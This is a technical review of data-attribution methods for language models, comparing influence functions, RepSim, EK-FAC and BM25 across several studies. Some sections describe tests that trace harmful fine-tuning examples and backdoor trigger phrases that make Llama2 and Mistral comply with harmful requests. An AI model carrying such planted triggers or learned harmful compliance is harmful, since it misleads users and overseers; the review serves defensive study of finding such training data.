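The first factor depends only on the errors, and the second is the similarity of the hidden states. RepSim in effect uses only the second. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) splits the full influence function in a similar way, into a similarity term and a loss term for each of the two examples.

Discarding the errors loses information. If the model already predicts a document perfectly, r is zero and another training step on it would leave W unchanged, but RepSim could still rank it first. If two nearly identical film reviews have opposite labels, training on one makes the classifier worse at the other, yet their hidden states match closely. But discarding the errors also prevents a few documents with large errors from dominating the ranking, which mattered a lot in earlier tests.

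### Earlier tests on classifiers

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared attribution scores on classifiers of images, text and tabular data in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). They checked whether each method's top-ranked training example for a test input belonged to the class the model had predicted. In a harder version, they merged the classes at random into two, trained the model on the merged classes, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test input.

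| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Gradient dot product | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Dot product of last hidden states | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Cosine of last hidden states | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Hanawa and colleagues found that cosine similarity between hidden states easily beat influence functions, but cosine similarity between gradients did better still. This suggests that using gradients wasn't the main problem with influence functions.

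The influence function and the gradient dot product failed because they favor training examples with long gradients. A dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose the right training example has a gradient of length 1 that points in exactly the query's direction. An irrelevant example with a gradient of length 100 scores higher if its cosine with the query exceeds 0.01. Hanawa and colleagues found that very long gradients were rare, yet almost every training example these two methods selected had one, and they selected the same few images for test images of different classes. (For the influence function, the length that matters is that of the gradient after the curvature correction.) Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it divides the dot product by both lengths.

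Hanawa and colleagues meant the class tests to check whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user, but the tests don't measure influence. A user would hardly accept, for example, that a picture shows a cat because the model had seen a similar dog.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring how training examples affect a prediction, because they retrained the model without some of them. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of a sentence and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, trained again, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell.

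On the sentiment data, removing 500 examples lowered the probability by 0.43 to 0.54 with every method, compared with 0.02 for 500 random examples. On the other dataset, the better method depended on how many examples Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed. With 50 removed, the probability fell by 0.09 to 0.11 for the hidden-state measures and by 0.04 for the influence function, about the same as for random removal. With 500 removed, it fell by 0.41 for the influence function and by 0.27 to 0.31 for the hidden-state measures. So a query's nearest neighbours do affect the model's prediction, at least when they are removed in groups from the training data of a small classifier.

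They also looked at an error that such models learn, which is to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. When the model made this error, a good method should return training examples whose sentences overlap heavily. The average overlap was 40% for random examples, 43% for those ranked highest by the influence function, 56% for hidden-state cosine and 55% for gradient cosine. Dividing by vector length again accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, training examples with a high loss dominated the influence rankings for many different inputs.

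The influence scores in these comparisons used only the last layer of BERT. Using the top five layers took about five minutes per test input, or six days for the sentiment test set's 1,821 inputs. Hidden-state similarity took about 0.2 seconds for all 1,821. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues warned that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all", and the hidden-state rankings correlated only modestly with the gradient-based ones.

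### Twenty harmful examples among 250

Li and colleagues studied the same question in chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. In their first task, the training data mixed ordinary instructions with 20 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer. Fine-tuning on such a mixture raised Llama2's rate of compliance with new harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone left the rate at 0.48%. For harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, Li and colleagues ranked the training data with each method and counted a ranking as correct if one of the 20 harmful examples came first.

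The paper tests three mixtures, but it gives the number of ordinary examples as 20, 120 and 240 in the text and as 20, 60 and 230 in the results table. The table is probably right, because the harmful shares it lists (50%, 25% and 8%) fit its own numbers and not the text's 120.

With equal numbers of harmful and ordinary examples, the influence methods did well. A harmful example came first for 92.5% to 95% of queries on Llama2 and 82.5% to 92.5% on Mistral. In the mixture with 230 ordinary examples, their accuracy collapsed:

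| Method | Llama2 accuracy | Llama2 coverage | Mistral accuracy | Mistral coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| RepSim | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

On Llama2, the gradient dot product and LiSSA were right for at most about one in 300 queries, while picking a document at random would be right 8% of the time. Independent random errors would lower accuracy only to 8%, so something systematic was putting ordinary examples at the top of the rankings.

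The result could have come from a single document with a very long gradient ranking first for every query, rather than from a bias against harmful examples in particular. Accuracy would then be either 0% or 100%, depending on the document, and 230 of the 250 candidates would make it 0%. Hanawa and colleagues had found this failure in image classifiers.

Other work makes the explanation more plausible, though it doesn't settle what happened in Llama2. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) found that influence functions may overestimate the influence of tokens with large gradients. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found standard influence functions ineffective at discovering harmful training records and had to adapt them. Li and colleagues didn't compare against the cosine of the gradients, so their results can't show whether dividing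 by length would have closed the gap with RepSim.

RepSim looks weaker on coverage, which here counts how many of the 20 harmful examples appear in a method's top 20 documents. On Llama2, RepSim's top 20 contained about ten of them. On Mistral it contained about three, compared with two for the influence methods and 1.6 for a random list. RepSim nearly always put a harmful example first, but someone who used its top 20 to clean Mistral's training data would have missed most of the harmful examples.

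### Classes and backdoors

The second task used three datasets of 1,000 examples each. The top document counted as correct if it belonged to the query's class. *Emotion* has five classes, one for each feeling the model must recognise. *Grammars* has ten, each a way of transforming a sentence, such as reversing the order of its words. *MathQA* has ten kinds of arithmetic problem.

In the third task, the training data contained backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make an otherwise cautious model comply with harmful requests. The top document was correct if it contained the same trigger as the query. The table shows accuracy. The "Influence" columns give the range across LiSSA, DataInf and the gradient dot product.

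| Dataset | Influence, Llama2 | RepSim, Llama2 | Influence, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotion* | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% | 35.5–43.8% | 92.2% |
| *Grammars* | 14.0–39.0% | 100% | 32.0–54.1% | 100% |
| *MathQA* | 98.0–99.0% | 100% | 94.0–96.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% | 79.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 3 triggers | 32.7–52.0% | 100% | 31.0–39.0% | 100% |
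| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% | 16.3–20.0% | 95.7% |

The influence methods did well on *MathQA*, where each of the ten classes has its own template. Two problems about leftover pizza differ only in their numbers, and their answers follow the same reasoning, so their gradients are probably very similar. In *Grammars*, by contrast, two sentences that the model has to reverse may have no words in common.

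The scores in the backdoor rows decline partly because more triggers mean more groups to choose from. If the examples without a trigger form one more group of the same size, a random choice is right half the time with one trigger, a quarter of the time with three and a sixth of the time with five. By that standard, 73% with one trigger isn't very impressive, and DataInf's 16.3% on Mistral with five triggers is no better than guessing.

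RepSim's high scores may also have been easier to achieve than they look. Most triggers had their own stock opening for the reply, so documents with the same trigger shared similar wording as well as similar behaviour. Li and colleagues did not test a text-search method such as BM25, which might have done nearly as well on the templates and triggers.

### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions fail on large language models. The first is that errors in estimating the inverse Hessian are inevitable at this scale. They measured these errors on a problem small enough to solve exactly, a single linear layer trained on a few handwritten digits. With 20 digits and 100,000 parameters, the exact calculation took 880 seconds. DataInf took about 2 seconds, but its error of 0.519 was hardly better than the 0.533 they got by leaving the Hessian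 out. Ten iterations of LiSSA reduced the error to 0.431 in 12 seconds.

LiSSA's results on the chat models also suggest that it approximated the inverse Hessian poorly. Li and colleagues again used ten iterations, and on Mistral LiSSA's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the gradient dot product's in all nine settings. Kwon and colleagues had found the same when they compared DataInf with LiSSA. If LiSSA barely changes the gradient dot product's ranking, its failure is weak evidence about how well an accurate inverse Hessian would work.

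Running LiSSA for longer improved its accuracy on the harmful mixture, but it remained below RepSim's. The longer runs made no difference on *Grammars* or *MathQA*. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that approximation error wasn't the only cause. The *MathQA* result provides little evidence, since accuracy there was already close to 100%.

Li and colleagues' second explanation is that it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged, while the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. They scored the training data at successive checkpoints to see whether accuracy improved as the loss settled. Accuracy improved on the backdoor task, fell on the harmful mixture and *Grammars*, and fluctuated on *MathQA*. They suggest that near convergence the gradient no longer points steadily towards a minimum, and that a large network may have many minima.

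Large gradients could also explain the falling accuracy. Once the model has learned the harmful examples, its errors on them are small, and so are their gradients. The examples it still gets wrong then rank highest.

In the abstract of the published version, Li and colleagues present the third explanation as the most fundamental. Influence functions rely on changes in the parameters, which don't necessarily correspond to changes in the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 whether the examples were ordinary or harmful, but its rate of harmful compliance changed by 0.24 percentage points with ordinary examples and 91 with harmful ones. In small networks trained on digits, parameter change tracked accuracy, but the correlation weakened as the networks grew. The influence methods still failed when Li and colleagues changed how many layers of Llama2 they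 fine-tuned, or which ones.

The Llama2 comparison shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score also depends on direction. It is the dot product of the parameter change with the query's gradient, so two changes of the same length can have very different scores.

### What the labels establish

The accuracy and coverage scores rest on the assumption that the labelled documents are the influential ones. Li and colleagues say they "regard" the harmful examples as the most influential and "expect" the same of documents in the query's class.

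There is good evidence that the 20 harmful examples, as a group, made Llama2 more likely to comply with harmful requests. It complied with about 90% of such requests when the examples were in the training data and with under 1% when they weren't. This doesn't show that any one of the 20 did more to produce a particular answer than any ordinary example did.

Li and colleagues illustrate the task with a numbered guide to insider trading. RepSim's top document was a numbered guide to identity theft, while DataInf's was an ordinary answer about recycling paper. RepSim's choice looks much better, and it may be. But the loss on the query covers every token of the answer, including many list numbers, headings and connecting phrases that the model could have learned from either document. Whether the model complies at all probably depends on the first few tokens, so a document could have a large effect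 on the loss and almost none on compliance. DataInf's choice may still have been simply an error.

Class labels are a weaker guide to influence. Koh and Liang found that some training 7s were harmful. An accurate influence method would leave these out of its list of helpful examples, which would lower its coverage of the class.

Relevance and influence can come apart in language models too, as they did when the *LoRIF* study compared RepSim with LoGRA.

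In their one retraining experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models on only the documents each method selected, and compared their validation accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on everything. This measures how well a model can learn the task from each subset. A model could learn it very well from a small, varied set of clear examples even if those examples had little effect on the original model, which had hundreds of similar ones to learn from. To show that the influence methods had misjudged influence, Li and colleagues would have had to remove each method's top-ranked documents and train again, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did with BERT.

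## The case that influence functions work when estimated better

Li and colleagues gave three reasons why influence functions fail on large language models: errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and a reliance on parameter changes. Better estimates should fix most of the failures if approximation errors cause them, but can't help if parameter changes are the wrong thing to measure. The evidence suggests that the failures come mostly from poor estimation, although one of the largest recent improvements came from changing the loss rather than the Hessian.

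### Whether the inverse Hessian matters

Even a perfect inverse Hessian would probably have changed little in Li and colleagues' tests. If the curvature estimate uses one outer product per document, a model fine-tuned on 250 documents has measurable curvature in at most 250 of about 2.1 million directions. In the remaining directions, more than 99.9% of the total, the damped Hessian is just the damping constant λ, so its inverse scales them all by 1/λ. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

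The trouble is that the remaining 0.1% are the only directions that count. (The reasoning from here to the end of the worked numbers is a calculation from the formula, not a published result.) Along a direction with curvature s, the correct multiplier is 1/(s + λ), and the identity argument replaces it with 1/λ. The error is

1/λ − 1/(s + λ) = s / (λ(s + λ))

This is zero where the loss is flat. Where s is much larger than λ, the multiplier is too large by a factor of 1 + s/λ. In the earlier two-document example, the first parameter had a curvature of 10 and the damping was 0.1, so the factor is 101.

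The documents' gradients have no component in the flat directions. When the curvature is an average of outer products of these gradients, a direction is flat only if every document's gradient is at right angles to it. The same is true of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is zero along a direction only if a small move that way doesn't change the model's predictions on any training document, and so doesn't change the losses either. The flat directions therefore add nothing to any document's score, however many there are.

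The usual damping is also small compared with the curvature in the directions that aren't flat. Kwon and colleagues' rule sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature over all directions, including the flat ones. With d parameters and n documents, the average curvature in the non-flat directions is therefore at least 10d/n times λ, or about 1,300 times λ for a LoRA layer with 32,768 parameters and 250 documents. A few very steep directions could account for most of this average, so the Hessian may matter much more for some documents than for others.

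An accurate inverse would also counteract long gradients, which may have caused Llama2's near-zero accuracy on the harmful mixture. Suppose one document's gradient g is at right angles to those of all the other documents. With n documents, the curvature along g is ‖g‖²/n, so with little damping the document's score is about n·(∇L(q)·g)/‖g‖². At a fixed angle to the query gradient, doubling the length of g doubles the dot product but halves this score. For example, suppose there are 250 documents and the query gradient has length 1. An irrelevant document whose gradient has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02 with the query gradient has a dot product of 2, while a perfectly aligned document whose gradient has length 1 has a dot product of 1. With damping of 0.01, their corrected scores are about 0.05 and 71. The correction would be smaller in practice because real gradients overlap.

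In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Eschenhagen and colleagues compared approximations of the Hessian on small classifiers and found that better approximations consistently gave better attributions. Most of the loss in attribution quality came from K-FAC's inaccurate curvature estimates, which EK-FAC corrects.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compared EK-FAC with the gradient dot product on language models, using the same gradients for both so that only the Hessian differed. In a search for documents that had taught a model invented facts, EK-FAC found 59% of them on average and the gradient dot product found 7%. In a separate test on another model, they removed each method's top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy on the queried facts fell by 30 percentage points with EK-FAC and by 7 with the gradient dot product.

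### What the score predicts for an unfinished model

The second explanation was that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, but nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence estimates for neural networks often match retraining poorly but tend to match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which doesn't require a minimum.

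The PBRF starts from the trained parameters θ̂, in whatever state training left them, and asks which parameters θ would minimise

(1/n) · Σ KL(pᵢ(θ̂) ‖ pᵢ(θ)) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖² + ε · L(z, θ)

Here pᵢ(θ) is the model's predicted probabilities on document i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive when they differ. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions, the second penalises changes to its parameters, and the third gives document z its extra weight. This formula applies to the usual language-model loss, and other losses need other Bregman divergences in place of KL.

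When ε is zero, the answer is θ̂ itself, because the first two terms are zero there and can't go any lower. For a small ε, the first term is approximately ½ δᵀGδ, where δ is the change in the parameters and G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Setting the gradient of the whole expression to zero gives

δ = −ε · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the damped influence formula, derived without assuming convergence. Here λ sets how strongly the PBRF penalizes changes to the parameters, so damping is no longer a numerical repair.

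Schioppa and colleagues are pessimistic about using the same formula to predict the effect of retraining. They tried to explain earlier negative results, including *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021). In those experiments, influence rankings correlated poorly with the effects of retraining and changed considerably with the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Random differences between training runs can also produce low correlations, but Schioppa and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates declined over training even when they removed all randomness.

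Following a small change through training shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −η times the gradient. If uₜ is the rate at which the parameters at step t respond to the document's weight, then

uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) uₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

The last term is the effect the document adds at this step. The first term carries forward its effects from all earlier steps. These shrink where the loss curves upwards, because the multiplier 1 − ηs is below 1, and grow where it curves downwards, because the multiplier is above 1. With the curvature of −5 from Schioppa and colleagues' image model and an illustrative learning rate of 0.01, an effect grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. In their experiments, the response grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, until a first-order formula no longer described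 it.

They therefore took a few extra gradient steps on the influential examples, instead of deleting them and retraining, and this corrected wrong predictions in language and vision models.

### Following the training run

Another response to the convergence problem is to model training itself. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up the gradient dot products at several saved checkpoints, each weighted by the learning rate. Schioppa and colleagues point out that this leaves out the carried-forward term, which is the effect of a change at one step on the next. TracIn therefore gives the same total in whatever order the steps occur.

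SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on approximate unrolling, puts the term back. It divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. Over K steps the pushes then form a geometric series, and a direction with curvature s gets the multiplier

(1 − (1 − ηs)ᴷ) / s

After many training steps, this factor approaches 1/s, as in the influence function. After a few steps, it is close to ηK in every direction, which gives the same ranking as the gradient dot product. Whether the influence function or the gradient dot product is more accurate depends on how long the model trained.

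In the two-document example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and no damping, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.22 after 10 steps. After 100 steps, A still scores 0.45, but B scores 1.76. A model trained for only 10 steps would be influenced more by A, and the exact inverse Hessian would wrongly rank B first. LiSSA produces the same series when it stops early, but its number of terms reflects how much compute the researcher used, not how long the model trained.

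MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the assumption of constant segments by differentiating through the actual training run. This gives the exact derivative for that run, but every query requires its own pass back through training.

SOURCE, which follows the training run, found 23% of the right documents in Yu and colleagues' search for invented facts, far fewer than EK-FAC. However, they compressed the gradients heavily for SOURCE and ignored how effects in one segment of training carry over into later ones, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

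### The direction of a parameter change

The third explanation treats influence as a matter of size. Li and colleagues write that a larger influence means a larger change of parameters, but the score also depends on the direction of that change:

change in the query's loss ≈ ∇L(q)·Δθ = ‖∇L(q)‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos φ

where Δθ is the parameter change and φ is the angle between it and the query's gradient. When Li and colleagues compared ordinary and harmful fine-tuning of Llama2, they measured ‖Δθ‖ but not the cosine.

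Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 20%, and the query's gradient has a length of 10. A move of 0.13, the distance in Li and colleagues' comparison, changes the loss by at most 1.3. Depending on the cosine between the move and the gradient, the probability could rise to about 73%, fall to about 5% or stay at 20%. To show that parameter changes can't predict behaviour, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare the predicted change in loss with the actual one.

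A narrower version of the objection still holds. A model's first few tokens can switch suddenly from refusal to agreement, while a first-order formula assumes that effects grow smoothly and add up. This mismatch would make influence functions bad at predicting the effect of removing all 20 harmful examples, but it is less clear why it would make them rank an answer about recycling paper above all 20.

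### Which layers to use

Calculating gradients for every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only a few layers. The choice of layers affects the results, but researchers disagree about which are best.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* argues for measuring influence in the first layer, the word embeddings, because influence in later layers suffers from what it calls cancellation. If nearly every training example uses a parameter, the examples can push it hard in opposite directions and get large influence scores through it, even though it barely changes. The clearest cases are biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In a small news classifier, 102 biases accounted for more of the total gradient than the 21,120 other parameters outside the embeddings, yet they changed about a sixth as much during training.

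The study checked this by deleting each method's most helpful training examples and retraining. With TracIn, leaving out the biases increased the average fall in the correct answer's score from 0.036 to 0.065. Using only the first layer increased it to 0.077, and using only the last layer reduced it to 0.016. According to a footnote, the analysis of the last layer covers only models trained as classifiers and may not hold for models that generate text.

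Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the idea on larger models, including Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to the training data of eight sentence-classification tasks and fine-tuned the models on it. They then removed the 30% of examples that influence scores ranked least helpful, and retrained. A layer's cancellation score hardly predicted how well this worked, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. They also proved by counterexample that adding parameters with high cancellation can make it easier to tell noisy examples from clean ones.

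On the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually did better than the embeddings. The final classification layer was generally the worst, and in Mistral the gap between the best and worst layers was 10–15%. Results also depended on how the scores were combined. Influence methods average over layers and validation examples by default, so a few very large scores can dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead counted votes from each layer and validation example for the training examples with the lowest scores. In their ranking of configurations for Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the final layer from twelfth place to joint first, which suggests that the final layer's scores contained useful information that averaging had hidden.

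Vitel and Chhabra offer this as a reply to Li and colleagues, who used the default averages over all layers, but it is only a partial reply. Vitel and Chhabra's main experiments looked for mislabelled examples that hurt a classifier overall, and averaging is easier for that task than for tracing the origin of one answer. When they averaged the scores in the usual way on Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

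### Teaching a model invented facts

The labels in most attribution tests are uncertain because the model may have learned the same thing from other data. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to remove this uncertainty. They used LoRA to teach invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and varied the training data in controlled ways.

In their first task, the model learns functions that always return the same value. Each function's name and value are tokens that did not exist in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in seven genres such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", and neither this phrasing nor the inputs in the queries appear in the documents. The main experiments use 50 functions.

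A harder version adds one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line about a different function, in exactly the same format as the query. A third set of training data teaches routing rules, for example that suitcases with a red strap go to the "Birch" queue and all others to "Cedar". The queries describe the same kind of object with a new word and an unseen combination of properties.

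For a fact with N documents, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N. BM25 did best by far, with average scores of 100% on the functions, 96% with distractors and 100% on the routing rules. RepSim scored 10%, 0% and 14%, although its accuracy was near-perfect in Li and colleagues' tests.

The two kinds of test favor different methods. Li and colleagues labeled whole classes of document, such as harmful answers, and a hidden state at the end of a text may well reflect its general type. In the new benchmark, all the documents about functions are of similar types and differ mainly in which function they describe, and a distractor looks almost identical to the query. BM25 has an advantage on this benchmark because each function's name is a unique word that appears in the query and in every relevant document. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs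 tests without this shortcut.

Gradient-based methods mostly did badly in their standard form. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from 88% to 7% and EK-FAC's from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to about zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 6%. With ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall also fell from 67% to 22% when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

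Yu and colleagues attribute the first decline to redundancy, but the number of times each model saw a document also changed. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and 4 times when there were 50. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of repeating a fact in different words from the effect of seeing each document less often.

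Each distractor ends in the same value token as the function it is paired with. Training on "The output of g(12) is", followed by that value, might make the model more likely to give the value after a similar prompt about f. If so, a method that ranks the distractor highly has found a real influence, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake. The distractors weren't necessary, because models trained without them answered every query correctly once each function had at least five documents, but they could still have influenced the models that trained on them.

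Fine-tuning on the functions also lowered one model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to 31.5%, and adding distractors lowered it to 19.7%. Attribution in a model that has lost so much general ability may not resemble attribution in a chatbot.

### Why confident tokens count for so little

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Both depend on the parameters only through p, so the chain rule gives

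gradient of cross-entropy = −(1/p) · ∇p

gradient of negative log-odds = −(1/(p(1 − p))) · ∇p

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as long as the other.

This is a serious problem for attribution, because a model that has learned a fact well predicts the token that states it with high confidence. At p = 0.99 the factor 1 − p is 0.01, while for an unpredictable filler word with p = 0.2 it is 0.8. Other things being equal, the filler word counts 80 times as much as the fact. The log-odds gradient has no such factor. Its length with respect to the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens is always between 1 and about 1.41.

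TRAK already uses log-odds, but its weighting of the documents reintroduces the factor. Yu and colleagues removed the weighting and used log-odds gradients in the other methods too, without changing the Hessian estimates for EK-FAC, LoGRA and TrackStar.

Their second change was to score a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens rather than all of them. A document about a function has roughly 240 tokens, and only a few of them state the value. In one model trained with distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 1%. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

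The table shows the average recall before and after these changes. SOURCE and TRAK had no token-level scores, so only the loss changed for them.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 59% → 100% | 6% → 100% | 19% → 55% |
| Gradient dot product | 7% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 4% → 31% |
| LoGRA | 8% → 92% | 0% → 74% | 6% → 18% |
| TrackStar | 14% → 96% | 3% → 13% | 7% → 32% |
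| SOURCE | 23% → 100% | 3% → 8% | 8% → 34% |
| TRAK | 36% → 37% | 0% → 24% | 3% → 3% |

Across all three tasks, making both changes raised recall for the six methods that allowed them, by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. TrackStar probably gained least because it rescales each document's gradient in a way that may favor short documents, though Yu and colleagues did not confirm this.

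Much of the trouble with distractors in general arises because they are short. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so averaging over tokens dilutes its score much less than a long document's. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall from 18% to 99%, with no token selection.

On the routing rules, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds also changed which words the gradient dot product scored highest, from the names of the items to the words for the outcome. One relevant document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

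Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) object in *Correcting Influence* that these token scores treat the tokens of a document as independent, although each token's score also reflects the words around it. This makes it risky to say that a particular word caused an answer, but it matters less if the scores are used only to rank documents.

A more basic objection is that the log-odds version is no longer the influence function, because the derivation uses the gradient of the loss that training minimised, which was cross-entropy. If the model already predicts a token with 99% confidence, giving that token slightly more weight changes little. But the model may have learned the fact from that token much earlier, and the token's gradient has shrunk because the model learned it. A score that ignores the model's confidence could therefore be worse at predicting the effect of a small change in the token's weight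 and better at predicting the result of training without the document. This is a conjecture that retraining can test.

An accurate Hessian might partly have the same effect. Suppose a token has only two possible values and alone determines the curvature in some direction. Its gradient in that direction is proportional to 1 − p, and the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). Dividing the gradient by the curvature cancels the factor 1 − p if the damping is much smaller than the curvature. Real models are far more complicated, but this cancellation may be one reason why EK-FAC, with almost no damping, did so much better than the gradient dot product before Yu and colleagues changed the loss.

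### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

For the retraining test, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues had built from encyclopedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. Each method ranked all the examples for each fact. Yu and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked examples, keeping the total removed the same for every method, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again. The accuracy drop is measured against models retrained on all the data, which got 86% of the 50 facts right.

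The table gives the drop after removing 11,522 examples, under 1% of the data, and the share of the facts' labelled supporting documents among them.

| Documents removed | Accuracy drop (points) | Supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 23 | 18% |
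| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 46 | 28% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All labelled supporting documents | 9 | 100% |

This is good evidence that better estimates find documents with a larger effect on the model. The new loss accounted for most of the improvement, since selecting the top ten tokens changed the drop by no more than six points in either direction. The Hessian also made a large difference, because EK-FAC's drop was twice that of the gradient dot product even after both changes.

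BM25 beat the published versions of TRAK and the gradient dot product at this size, though not by much given its standard error of 5 points. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when Yu and colleagues removed fewer examples. With 2,000 removed, the drop was 3 points for both BM25 and the gradient dot product, 9 for TRAK and 13 for EK-FAC. With 5,000 removed, it was 5 points for BM25 and 25 for EK-FAC.

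The test covers only 50 facts, so a drop of 9 points means four or five more wrong answers. Most results are averages over eight retraining runs, but those for BM25 and the labelled documents use at most three. The repeated runs measure the noise from retraining, but not how much the results would change with a different set of 50 facts.

With the log-odds rankings, removing the top-ranked documents also lowered accuracy on other facts involving the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on unrelated facts changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the general pattern of an answer from some of the removed documents, which also contained evidence for particular facts. The drop on the 50 facts was still about three times as large as the drop on related ones.

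Accurate attributions took a lot of compute. For 5,000 documents and a 4-billion-parameter model, computing the EK-FAC and gradient dot product scores together took 39 hours on one graphics processor, while RepSim took about 7 minutes and BM25 took 6 seconds. All the queries had short answers, a single token in the benchmark of invented facts, whereas Li and colleagues studied harmful replies many sentences long. Yu and colleagues didn't include RepSim in the retraining test, so their results don't show whether removing its top-ranked documents would have changed the model more than removing EK-FAC's.

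## The case for text search when the question is where a fact came from

In Yu and colleagues' retraining test, BM25 found far more of the supporting documents than EK-FAC did, but removing the documents it returned changed the model less than removing EK-FAC's did. Someone checking a chatbot's claim may not care how much removing a document changes the model. They need a document that states the claim, so they can see who wrote it and decide whether to believe it. A search engine can find one without computing gradients.

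### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 goes through the words of the query, works out a score for each one that the document contains, and adds up the scores:

score(q, d) = Σ log((N + 1)/Nₜ) · (k + 1)·f / (k·(1 − b + b·L/A) + f)

The sum runs over the words t in the query. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and Nₜ is the number that contain t. The word t occurs f times in the document, which is L words long, and the average document is A words long. The user chooses the constants k and b, commonly 1.5 and 0.75. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) presents BM25 as part of a probabilistic theory of relevance, but each part of the formula also makes sense by itself.

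The logarithm measures how rare the word is. In a corpus of a million documents, a word in half of them scores 0.69, while a name in ten of them scores 11.5.

The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once has its rarity score multiplied by 1. Two occurrences raise the multiplier to 1.43 and ten raise it to 2.17, but it never exceeds 2.5. A page that repeats "Paris" a hundred times therefore scores only slightly higher than one that repeats it ten times.

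The term with L corrects for length, because a long document contains more of the query's words by chance. A single occurrence of a word counts for 0.69 in a document twice the average length and 1.29 in a document half the average length. Setting b to zero turns the correction off.

### Three documents scored by hand

Suppose the query is "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of: Paris", and the corpus contains these three one-sentence documents:

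- a plain statement: "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris."
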